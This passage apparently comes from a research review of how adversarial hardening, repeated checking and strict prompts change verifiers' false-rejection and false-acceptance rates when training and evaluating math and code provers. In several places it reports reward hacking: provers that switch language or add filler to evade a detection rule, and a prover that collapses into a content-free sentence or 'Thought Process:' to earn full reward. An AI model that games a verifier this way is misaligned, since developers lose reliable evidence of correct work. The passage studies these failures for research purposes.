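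Researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each pairing an attack with an ordinary response labelled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. A language model trained with the hardened reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a conventional reward model.

Bukharin and colleagues also compared the two reward models on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table gives the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

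| Part of RewardBench | Conventional training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat, hard cases | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |

Adversarial training lowered the model's score by about a point on easy chat comparisons and raised it by almost three on hard ones, so it didn't make the model worse at ordinary comparisons overall. The small overall gain is not reliable, because Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which version of a model to keep. The benchmark was therefore no longer a fresh test, and their selection method could account for 0.7 points.

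These figures also measure ranking. In a large pool of solutions, the share of correct-incorrect pairs that a verifier puts in the right order equals the area under its ROC curve. Two verifiers can have the same area even if their curves cross, with one better at strict thresholds and the other at lenient ones. The two responses in each RewardBench pair also share a prompt, so the scores don't measure offsets between prompts. The result makes a large loss of discrimination unlikely, but a developer can't use it to determine how many good responses the hardened model would reject at a given threshold.

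Two other findings hint at a drawback. Adding about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the reward model's training data produced the best language models, and adding more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them. Their method also labels each attack as the worse response without human review. When they attacked Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest of three existing reward models, human judges confirmed 79% of the attacks. If some of the rest were acceptable responses, a model trained on such pairs would learn to mark down acceptable work.

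*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), an older study of classifiers that screen story continuations for injuries, shows the kind of good text that a filter tends to reject. It lists harmless passages from ordinary test data that all four of its classifiers wrongly flagged. In one, a character has already cut himself by accident, and the continuation has him say that it didn't hurt. In another, the narrator has just pulled something out of a cut in his face, and the continuation describes a cracked mirror. Both continuations follow an injury, but neither adds one. The four classifiers evidently all relied on nearby mentions of injury, a cue that is useful on average but wrong in these cases. Making any of them stricter would tend to remove more passages like these.

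### A strict verifier that rejects two correct solutions in five

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured a false-acceptance rate of 2.0% and a false-rejection rate of 39.2% for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. A low false-acceptance rate can therefore be misleading on its own, though both figures depend on how they measured them.

The held-out set contained 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,500, with their correct answers. Half of the answers were then made incorrect by changing the numbers in them. A correct solution with an altered number may be easier to catch than a mistake in a prover's own reasoning, so the false-acceptance rate in training is probably higher than the measured 2.0%. The 39.2% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from correct answers, though these are reference answers and not a prover's own.

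El Mansouri and colleagues also had to choose a threshold for the model's continuous score, and they treated every positive score as acceptance. Zero is a natural cut-off only if the model was trained to separate correct from incorrect solutions there. With a lower threshold, the model would accept more correct solutions and more incorrect ones, but the two acceptance rates at a single threshold don't show how fast either would rise. AceMath-7B-RM might therefore be a good verifier with a badly placed threshold or a poor one at any threshold.

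El Mansouri and colleagues also trained provers with this strict model and with a more balanced one based on Llama 3.1, which accepted 21.6% of incorrect solutions and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. The provers trained with the balanced model did better. Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% on GSM8K with the balanced model and 52.5% with the strict one, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 72.6% and 70.9%. If errors were random, the strict model should have given better results, because it has the higher J (0.59 against 0.46) and J alone would set the speed of learning in the variant of GRPO they used, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

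They used a single random seed, so the smaller gap may be noise. The larger gap suggests that the error rates on altered answers didn't hold for the provers' own solutions, or that the strict model's rejections followed a pattern that distorted what the prover learned.

Adjusting the rewards for the measured error rates raised the prover's result from 52.5% to 59.2%. In this variant of GRPO, the adjustment multiplies every difference in reward by 1/J, or about 1.7 for the strict model, so training pushes harder in the same direction. The adjustment cannot restore credit to the correct solutions that the verifier rejected, which may be why the prover still finished behind the one trained with the balanced model.

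### Which correct solutions the verifier sees

Some of the extra false rejections after hardening could come from the proportions of the training data. A verifier that learns to output a probability also learns how common correct solutions are. Suppose it gives a borderline solution a 70% chance of being correct after training on an even mixture. The developer then adds mistakes of the same general kind until only a fifth of the data is correct. The odds fall by a factor of four, from 7:3 to 7:12, and the probability falls to 37%. With a cut-off of 50%, the verifier now rejects the solution. The odds for every solution fall by the same factor, so the ranking is unchanged and the verifier has only moved along its ROC curve.

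All three adversarial methods train on equal numbers of good and bad examples. Kirchner and colleagues balanced each prover's correct and incorrect solutions, Juneja and colleagues used reference steps for half of the examples, and Bukharin and colleagues paired every attack with an ordinary response. Equal numbers don't guarantee varied correct examples, though. Juneja and colleagues took all their correct steps from reference solutions, so the verifier's training data included none in an unusual style. Bukharin and colleagues required each ordinary response to score above the target model's average for that prompt, which excluded good responses that the model scored below that average.

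Kirchner and colleagues ran into a related problem. Most of the correct solutions came from helpful provers and most of the incorrect ones from sneaky provers. If the two kinds of prover write differently, a verifier can learn to judge solutions by style. For example, if 450 of 500 solutions in a helpful style are correct, and 50 of 500 in a sneaky style are correct, a verifier that accepts only the helpful style gives the right verdict 90% of the time and rejects only 10% of the correct solutions. But it rejects every correct solution from anyone who happens to write in the sneaky style.

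To check whether a verifier could learn the provers' styles, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which prover had written a solution. By the end of the first round it guessed almost perfectly, but in the last round it did no better than chance. They think that solutions from provers that are easy to tell apart do little to make a verifier more robust. With their second reward, which gives a flat penalty for solutions of the wrong kind, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout, and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. A verifier that has learned the provers' styles may therefore both accept incorrect solutions and reject correct ones, although Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether it rejects correct solutions in a sneaky style.

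### Capacity and the attacks used in training

A verifier with more capacity can check a solution instead of relying on a cue like style. Kirchner and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this in a version of the game where the prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. Larger verifiers became robust in fewer rounds, up to a hundredth of the prover's size. Provers trained with larger verifiers also reached a higher peak accuracy before they began to exploit them. A prover trained this way improves only while correct solutions tend to outscore incorrect ones, so a higher peak suggests that the larger verifiers also recognised correct work better.

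Juneja and colleagues tested generators and verifiers with 8 and 13 billion parameters. Using the larger size for both raised the solvers' average accuracy by about 3.8 points. Most of the gain came from the larger generator, perhaps because it produced a wider range of errors. However, the 13-billion model was from the older Llama 2 family, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of the starting model's quality.

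A more varied attacker matters because robustness to one kind of attack doesn't reliably transfer to others. The verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues hardened with score-only provers were only sometimes more robust to the other two kinds of attack. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that language-model judges hardened against known exploits improved on those exploits but remained partly vulnerable to new ones. A developer may therefore have to harden a verifier repeatedly, and if each round makes it reject a few more correct solutions, the losses could add up.

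### Moving the threshold after hardening

Adversarial training can also shift all the scores while improving the curve. Suppose that before hardening, correct solutions score 1 on average and incorrect ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 0, both error rates are 15.9%. After hardening, the averages are 0.5 and −2.5, so the two groups are farther apart.

If a developer keeps the old threshold after adversarial training, false acceptances fall to 0.6%, but false rejections nearly double, to 30.9%. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 returns false rejections to 15.9%, with false acceptances at only 2.3%. At −1, both rates are 6.7%. The hardened verifier is better throughout, and the rise in false rejections came from keeping the old threshold.

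### The missing experiment

None of these studies scored the same correct solutions with one verifier before adversarial training and after each round of it. This would take little compute compared with the training.

The correct solutions should come from the original prover, the helpful prover of every round, people, and a model from another family, and none should have appeared in training. The incorrect ones should include ordinary mistakes and fresh attacks on each version of the verifier, from attackers with equal training budgets. A full ROC curve for each version and each kind of incorrect solution would let a reader compare false-rejection rates at the same false-acceptance rate, such as 1%, 5% or 15%.

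The design also needs a control, a verifier of the same size trained on an equal number of additional ordinary solutions. Without it, an improvement from more data would look like an improvement from adversarial data. Several training runs per condition would show how much the curves vary by chance.

About 2,800 correct solutions would be enough to measure a false-rejection rate near 8% to within one percentage point. The strict end of the curve needs more than 1,000 incorrect solutions, because at that number a false-acceptance rate of 1% means only ten wrongly accepted solutions.

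Kirchner and colleagues had most of the data needed to separate changes in the verifier from changes in the prover, since they trained a verifier in every round and sampled up to 2,560 solutions per test problem from every helpful prover. They would also have needed to score each prover's solutions with every round's verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both error rates on the prover's own outputs at the start and end of training. These rates are also useful because they describe the errors the prover encounters, but they combine the effects of both changes.

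If the curves for ordinary mistakes stay the same from round to round, any extra false rejections come from the threshold. If the curves rise for both ordinary mistakes and attacks, adversarial training has improved the verifier. If they rise for attacks but fall for ordinary mistakes, that would be the trade-off known from image classifiers. And if the verifier accepts fewer correct solutions by people or other models but as many of the helpful prover's as before, it has learned to recognise the prover's way of writing.

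## What stricter and repeated checking does to the acceptance of correct solutions

A developer can also make a verifier more robust without training it, by having it check each solution several times, check it in smaller pieces or follow stricter instructions. The underlying model stays the same, so researchers can easily compare its verdicts on the same correct solutions before and after the change, as several studies of mathematical proofs and computer code have done.

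### Rejecting at the first objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested three versions of pessimistic aggregation on written proofs. In each, a single reported error is enough for rejection. (This is a different team from Huang, Zeng and colleagues, who built the hybrid verifier.)

- The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof several times in parallel.
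- The vertical version cuts the proof into chunks of a few lines and runs one check per chunk. Each check sees the whole proof but judges only its own chunk.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, down to a minimum chunk size. A proof drops out after any round that finds an error, so an obvious mistake costs only one check.

Their main test used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems that human experts scored out of seven, and counted only solutions with full marks as correct. For OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, they report the share of correct proofs accepted, T, and the balanced F1, which is the harmonic mean of T and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, S. S can therefore be calculated as F1 × T / (2T − F1). For a single check, T was 91.7% and F1 was 76.8%, so S was 66.1%.

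| GPT-5-mini on 1,000 proofs | One check | Progressive, up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Incorrect proofs rejected | 66.1% | 81.6% |
| Balanced F1 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Youden's J | 0.58 | 0.67 |

False rejections nearly doubled, from 8.3% to 15.0%, while false acceptances nearly halved, from 33.9% to 18.4%. J rose because false acceptances fell by more percentage points than false rejections rose, but a stricter threshold alone can also raise J.

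A rough calculation assumes that the single check's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct proofs and one for incorrect ones. Raising the check's threshold until it rejected 81.6% of incorrect proofs would then leave it accepting 81.6% of correct ones. The progressive version accepted 85.0% at the same rejection rate, so most of the change would be a move along the ROC curve, and about three points would come from better checking. It used 2.4 times as many tokens as a single check, whereas checking the whole proof twelve times used twelve times as many for a similar balanced F1.

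Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found a smaller loss. They trained a verifier on proofs in university-level mathematics and tested it on 94 other proofs. Requiring a proof to pass all eight checks lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%, a difference of fewer than two proofs, and raised the share of incorrect proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%.

If the eight checks had erred independently, they would have accepted only 19% of the correct proofs. The verifier must therefore reject mostly the same correct proofs each time, so repeating the check adds few false rejections. It also misses mostly the same errors, since about two-thirds of the incorrect proofs that pass one check pass all eight. Resubmitting a rejected proof unchanged would rarely help, which matters most on the hard problems where false rejections are concentrated.

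Training data also affected how often the same verifier rejected correct proofs. After expert-annotated proofs, most of them flawed, were added to its training data, it rejected 79.8% of incorrect proofs, up from 72.1%, but accepted only 56.8% of correct ones, down from 66.1%. When Kong and colleagues then added about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples, the verifier accepted 81.4% of correct proofs and still rejected 77.0% of incorrect ones.

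Huang and colleagues also tested their method inside a system that revises a proof until the verifier accepts it. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 of 42 points without verification, 17 with twelve repeated checks and 22 with the progressive version. But on one problem, its score fell from 6 to 4 with either form of verification. On a second set of problems, the system spoiled some solutions that were already correct, so a false rejection can do more harm than wasting an attempt.

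### Why a majority vote changes so little

In the same study, majority voting over repeated checks barely improved on a single check, while simple pessimistic aggregation kept improving as the number of checks grew. Huang and colleagues explain that a check detects a subtle error only occasionally, so a majority vote discards these rare findings, which pessimistic aggregation keeps.

Suppose half of the incorrect proofs contain an obvious error that each check catches 80% of the time, and the other half contain a subtle error that each check catches 20% of the time. One check catches 50% of all the errors. Rejecting a proof when a majority of five checks object catches 94.2% of the obvious errors and 5.8% of the subtle ones, still 50% overall. Rejecting it when at least one of the five checks objects catches nearly all the obvious errors and 67% of the subtle ones, or 84% overall. But if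 each check also independently raises a false objection to 2% of correct proofs, that rule rejects 9.6% of them.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the failure of majority voting to votes that are not independent. This fits with the shared blind spots described earlier, because when most checks miss the same errors, their votes agree more often than independent votes would.

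In results where false rejections are capped, extra votes soon stop helping. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* measured how many invalid solutions a whole-solution vote could reject while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, increasing the votes from 16 to 64 changed the share of invalid solutions rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam problems, a difference of one solution out of 58. On research-level problems, the share stayed at 35.6%. These figures overstate how well voting works, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results on the same solutions. With a threshold set beforehand on other solutions, as described earlier, the vote rejected none of the 58 invalid Putnam solutions.

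Repeated votes are still useful because they turn a yes-or-no verdict into a score with an adjustable threshold. A single judgment has no such threshold, so a judge that rejects more than 5% of valid solutions can meet a 5% cap on those rejections only by accepting everything. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a single judgment under this cap rejected no invalid solutions on two of three benchmarks. With 16 votes, the judge rejected 38.4% and 35.9% of invalid solutions on those two.

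Majority voting and pessimistic aggregation apply different thresholds to the same vote count, and other thresholds lie between them. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models judged outputs, and a few objections were enough to reject one. This rule accepted 95.5% of valid outputs and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones, while a majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid ones. Both rules rejected few invalid outputs because these judges approve readily.

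### Checking smaller pieces

Dividing a proof gives each check less to read but creates more opportunities for a false objection. The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, with every step labeled. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of the correct steps. The solutions average 9.3 steps, so if its errors were independent, only 58% of correct solutions would pass without a false objection. GPT-5 accepted 85.7% of correct solutions, so its false objections must be clustered, either in a few correct solutions or in the correct steps of incorrect ones.

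In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A separate call checks each module. Another call, the calibrator, reads all the objections and decides which ones count, using a written description of how strict to be. The whole procedure runs k times, and an objection upheld in any run counts against the proof. The baseline is the same model judging the whole proof, also k times.

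Errors are the positive class, so missed errors lower recall and false objections lower precision. As k grows, reports can only accumulate, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. On all three benchmarks, the modular method found more errors than the baseline at the same precision.

| Benchmark | Result as the number of runs grows |
|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | At eight runs, both methods find about 90% of incorrect steps. The modular method wrongly reports 28% fewer steps per proof. |
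| 100 research papers whose authors later corrected an error | At eight runs, both methods still miss roughly 40% of the known errors and report several other places per paper. |
| 16 research-level proofs that mathematicians refereed | With one run, recall is 0.66 and precision 0.77, against 0.54 and 0.76 for the baseline. With more runs, modular recall reaches 0.71 and the baseline's hardly moves. |

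The advantage is less clear for verdicts on whole proofs. On Hard2Verify, the modular method found many more of the incorrect proofs, but its precision was not consistently higher. The refereed set has only 24 errors, so the rise in recall from 0.66 to 0.71 means about one more error found. The set also has only three correct proofs, too few to estimate how often either method rejects a correct proof.

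When Barkallah and colleagues removed the calibrator's judgment and counted every objection, the modular method did worse than the baseline. Some objections concerned typos or harmless ambiguities, and others could come from the rewriting. Checking each original step in a separate call, with the whole solution in view, produced fewer false objections but also found fewer errors. This method needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as one call on the whole solution.

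### Stricter instructions

Changing the prompt can make a verifier much stricter without any extra checks. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tried three prompts on six models. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading brought false acceptances close to zero for most models but also made them reject many correct proofs. The researchers suggest that a model reading one step at a time may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

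An AI system then searched for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find errors. One of the 12 prompts it produced asked the model to act as an extreme sceptic, and another asked it to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs. Across all 12 prompts, the model found the right error in 137 of 140 incorrect proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. With some of the prompts, it rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

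Naik and colleagues' final verifier ran a new set of eight prompts in 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. Several of these prompts told the model to ignore gaps that a reader could easily fill. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b had a false-rejection rate and a false-acceptance rate of 14% each, both lower than with its best single prompt. Twelve calls with the same prompt did worse, even with the best threshold chosen afterwards. The prompts were tuned partly on proofs from this benchmark, which may make the result look better than it is, but they also improved accuracy on two other collections of proofs.

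Strict instructions therefore did the most harm when a single prompt decided the verdict. They reduced both false acceptances and false rejections when the verdict combined several differently worded checks and a proof could pass despite a few objections.

### When a code reviewer must explain and repair

Asking a language model to explain its verdict on a program, or to correct the program, can make it reject more correct code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave language models a task description and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the description. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and, if the verdict was no, a corrected program. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs in HumanEval,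 a standard set of Python tasks, under the first prompt, 22.0% under the second and 11.0% under the third.

Two replacement prompts dropped the request for a fix. One had the model list the task's requirements and check the program against each. With it, GPT-4o accepted 72.0% of the HumanEval programs, but its acceptance rate on MBPP, another set of Python tasks, fell from 63.7% to 48.3%. The other had the model describe the required and actual behaviour separately and then compare them, which raised the rates to 85.4% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP. However, the study included no faulty programs, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

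A follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), paired every correct program with a faulty version. Each cell in the table gives the false-rejection rate on HumanEval, followed by the false-acceptance rate.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
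| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

On HumanEval, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix led it to reject four more faulty programs and 77 more correct ones, and its J fell from 0.71 to 0.27. On MBPP, it rejected about 19 more faulty programs and 267 more correct ones. These results are consistent with a move far along the same ROC curve, since a verifier that already accepts only 2.4% of faulty programs has little to gain from being stricter.

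The trend is more reliable than the exact rejection rates, which differ between studies. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of HumanEval's correct programs under the verdict-only prompt in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 one. The effect also varied by model, and the request for an explanation by itself slightly reduced false rejections for Mistral and Gemini.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reasons the models gave. In nearly half, the model claimed that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the task needed "at most", and in 11.7% it misread the task. GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its own explanation in 61 cases, and in 93% of these it rejected a program that its explanation supported.

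Their remedy checks a model's rejection of a program against the corrected version the model supplies. A filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. It overturns the rejection if the original passes and the corrected version behaves identically or fails. Across the five models, the average false-rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The average false-acceptance rate on HumanEval rose by only about one percentage point.

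These gains overstate what a developer can expect in practice. The benchmark's tests decide which programs are correct, so the filter had something close to an answer key. A developer with equally good tests would hardly need a language model's verdict. Without such tests, the developer would depend on the generated ones, which can also be wrong.

### Whether the rejected solutions were correct

These false-rejection rates are reliable only if the solutions labelled correct are in fact correct. When a flawed solution is labelled correct, rejecting it for its real error counts as a false rejection, as in the earlier example of the hidden division by zero.

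Suppose graders mark 100 proofs as correct but miss an error in ten of them. A perfect verifier rejects only those ten, so its measured false-rejection rate is 10% even though it made no mistakes. A weaker verifier that accepts those ten but wrongly rejects five of the 90 sound proofs has a measured rate of 5%. Hardening a verifier can raise its measured rate in the same way, because whenever it starts catching an error that the graders missed, that counts as a new false rejection.

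Huang and colleagues reviewed a sample of IMO-GradingBench proofs that the graders had marked correct but the progressive method had rejected. They called an objection critical if it identified an error or gap that undermined the proof, minor if it concerned a typo or an easily fixed slip, and nonsense if the verifier had misunderstood the proof or the problem. The last two columns give the share of rejections that were mistaken under a strict standard, which allows rejection for a minor flaw, and under a lenient one, which doesn't.

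| Verifier | Critical | Minor | Nonsense | Mistaken, strict standard | Mistaken, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 10% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 | 90% | 95% |

The three stronger models had found a critical error in roughly half or more of these cases. Almost all of Qwen's objections were baseless, so most of the solutions it was recorded as falsely rejecting were in fact correct. Measured rates therefore exaggerate how often pessimistic checking rejects correct solutions, and they do so more for strong verifiers than for weak ones.

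The minor cases matter most for GPT-5, whose share of mistaken rejections is 10% or 55% depending on whether they count as mistakes. Huang and colleagues instructed the verifier to accept a proof with only minor, easily fixed issues, so under those instructions GPT-5 should have accepted those nine. The benchmark, however, labels a proof with six points out of seven as incorrect. When Naik and colleagues counted six-point proofs as correct too, the measured accuracy of most models changed.

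Kong and colleagues reached a much less favourable result for a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. It rejected 95 proofs that experts had judged valid, and Kong and colleagues classed 94 of these rejections as too strict. The model often treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a choice of notation as a serious error. The experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, so a proof could be judged valid despite minor flaws. But the classification of rejections has no category for errors that the experts missed. Any such error would have had to go under "other", which contains one case.

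The two reviews agree that strong verifiers seldom misunderstand a proof, but they disagree about how serious the flaws are, and neither settles the question. Huang and colleagues were judging their own method and had the verifier's objection in front of them, which could make a flaw look more serious than it would to a fresh reader. Their samples were also small. With 8 critical errors in 10 cases, the true share could plausibly be from 44% to 97%, and with 1 in 20 it could be up to 25%. The gap between Gemini and Qwen is too large to be chance, but the order of the three stronger models could easily be due to chance.

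Label errors also affect benchmarks of formal mathematics. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a formal statement matches the original problem. In one dataset, the method accepted only three statements that the benchmark labelled incorrect, and experts would have relabelled two of them as correct. In another, 8 of the 12 statements it flagged contained real defects. Label errors can therefore make both false acceptances and false rejections look more common than they are.

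In code review, ambiguous task descriptions could similarly lead a model to reject a program because it reads the task differently. But ambiguity can't explain why GPT-4o rejected 26% of a set of correct programs under one prompt and 73% of the same set under another, because the prompt doesn't change whether a program is correct.

Pessimistic checking may still reject more correct proofs than a single check after accounting for label errors. Of every 100 proofs labelled correct, GPT-5-mini's progressive check rejected 15. If half of those had critical errors, as in the sample, 7.5 were incorrect and at most 92.5 were correct, so the true false-rejection rate was about 8.1%. That is close to the 8.3% measured for a single check, but Huang and colleagues did not review the single check's rejections. If half of those were also justified, its rate would fall to about 4.5%, and progressive checking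 would nearly double the share of correct proofs rejected.

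## Whether strict verifiers push provers toward uniform solutions

Two verifiers with the same false-rejection rate can reject different kinds of correct solutions. At a rate of 10%, one may reject a tenth of the correct solutions of every kind, while another accepts all the conventional ones and rejects most of the unusual ones. A prover trained on a verifier's verdicts will write fewer solutions in the forms that the verifier tends to reject. If making the verifier stricter mainly causes it to reject more unusual correct solutions, the prover may end up writing every solution in much the same way.

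### How a gap in acceptance grows

Suppose half of a prover's correct solutions are in style A and half are in style B, and the verifier accepts 95% of those in style A and 60% of those in style B. After each round, a developer retrains the prover on the accepted solutions, and each style's share of the prover's correct solutions becomes its share of the accepted ones. Out of 1,000 correct solutions, the verifier accepts 475 in style A and 300 in style B, so style B's share falls from 50% to 38.7% (300 of 775). If the acceptance rates stay the same, its share keeps falling in later rounds.

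| Rounds of retraining | Share of correct solutions in style B | False-rejection rate on the prover's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.3% |

After ten rounds, style B had almost vanished, although its solutions were as correct as those in style A. The verifier had not changed, but its measured false-rejection rate fell by three-quarters because the prover had mostly stopped writing the solutions it rejects. A developer who measures the rate only on the prover's current output would conclude that the verifier had improved.

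The loss of a rare style is even harder to notice. If style B starts at 5% of correct solutions, it raises the overall false-rejection rate only from 5% to 6.75%, and its share falls to 0.5% after five rounds.

Hardening a verifier makes solutions more uniform only if the added rejections fall unevenly across styles. Each round multiplies the odds of style B against style A by the ratio of their acceptance rates, here 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. A hardened verifier that accepted 75% of both styles would reject many correct solutions but leave the shares unchanged, and random false rejections would do the same on average. With acceptance rates of 98% for style A and 90% for style B, style B would still have a 39.5% share after five rounds.

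Existing checkers can treat equivalent answers very differently. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that ran four configurations of widely used maths checkers on the same correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, and two configurations of one library disagreed on almost half. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms that it should have handled. It does little harm if a prover settles on one way to punctuate an answer, but it does more if a verifier's uneven verdicts steer the prover away from a method of proof.

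### Provers that changed form to suit a verifier

Egashira and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a prover will abandon a form its verifier rejects. In one run, the verifier gave no reward for a correct answer if a language-detection program classified the text as English. It rejected nearly every correct answer at first, but the rate soon fell as both models found ways around the rule. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words to its answers, so the program no longer classified them as English. OLMo's answers could still be correct, so the false rejections had made its writing worse without teaching it wrong arithmetic.

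That verifier rejected the form the models usually wrote in, so they received no reward unless they changed it, and learning visibly slowed. Rejecting a rare form would hardly slow learning, since the prover already writes mostly in accepted forms. Egashira and colleagues tracked accuracy and error rates, but not how varied the correct answers became.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a prover's reward came from its style. They trained a small prover, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition, with a step-level verifier's score as the only reward. With the verifier Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the prover never got more than about 4% of the answers right.

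To separate style from content, the researchers rephrased the trained prover's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained prover's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained prover's 0.641 and the rephrased ones 0.472. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395).

The prover had evidently learned a writing style that this verifier scores highly. But nearly all of its solutions were wrong, so the result is stronger evidence of false acceptances than of false rejections. A correct solution in plainer words might also score lower, but the experiment didn't test that. Tiwari and colleagues also rephrased ordinary solutions that no prover had tuned to a verifier, and the scores from two larger verifiers mostly changed by less than 0.1. A verifier may therefore give ordinary solutions similar scores whatever their style and still reward a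 particular style once a prover trains against it, although the two tests used verifiers of different sizes.

By the end of their other training run, the prover's solutions were all identical. The verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, checks for the first wrong step, and a solution's reward was the score of its worst step. The prover learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematical claim and so no error. The reward reached 1.0 within about 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

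Other collapses also happened because the verifier accepted too much. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a language-model judge accepted generic opening phrases, and after training 94% of the prover's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another, half of the ten runs on a set of competition problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar with their smallest verifier. A sample solution from that run repeats many times that it will define some useful concepts, then gives the age of Shawna's father as 385 dollars. Hardening the verifier should therefore reduce this kind of uniformity.

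### Why indistinguishable provers may still write in many ways

By the last round of Kirchner and colleagues' game, their very small model could no longer predict which prover had written a solution. This can look like a sign that solutions were becoming uniform.

But the accuracy of the guesses depends on how the two provers differ, not on how varied either one is. The model would do no better than chance if both provers wrote in the same ten styles in equal proportions, and it would always be right if each used a single style of its own. The result therefore doesn't show how many kinds of correct solution the helpful prover could still write.

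### Narrowing when every verdict is right

Uniform solutions can have causes other than false rejection. A developer may train the prover to write readably, in which case some uniformity is intended. Reinforcement learning also narrows a model's outputs even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this narrowing with ModeBench, a set of problems that have many correct solutions. It covers graph colouring, number puzzles, Python programs, algebra and planning under constraints. A program checks each response and also identifies which solution, or mode, it contains, ignoring differences in wording. In some tasks a mode is a different valid answer, and in others it is a different route to the same answer.

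The researchers measured variety as the probability that two correct responses to the same problem belong to different modes. They chose this over counting distinct correct solutions because a prover that is right more often has more chances to produce different ones. If q_c is the share of correct responses in mode c, the probability is 1 − Σ q_c². It is 0 if all correct responses are in the same mode and 0.5 if there are two equally common modes. In the two-style example, it falls from 0.50 to 0.17 after five rounds.

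Training Qwen2.5-3B on each of five kinds of problem with three reinforcement-learning methods reduced the variety of its solutions in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so on only 22. Accuracy generally held steady or rose.

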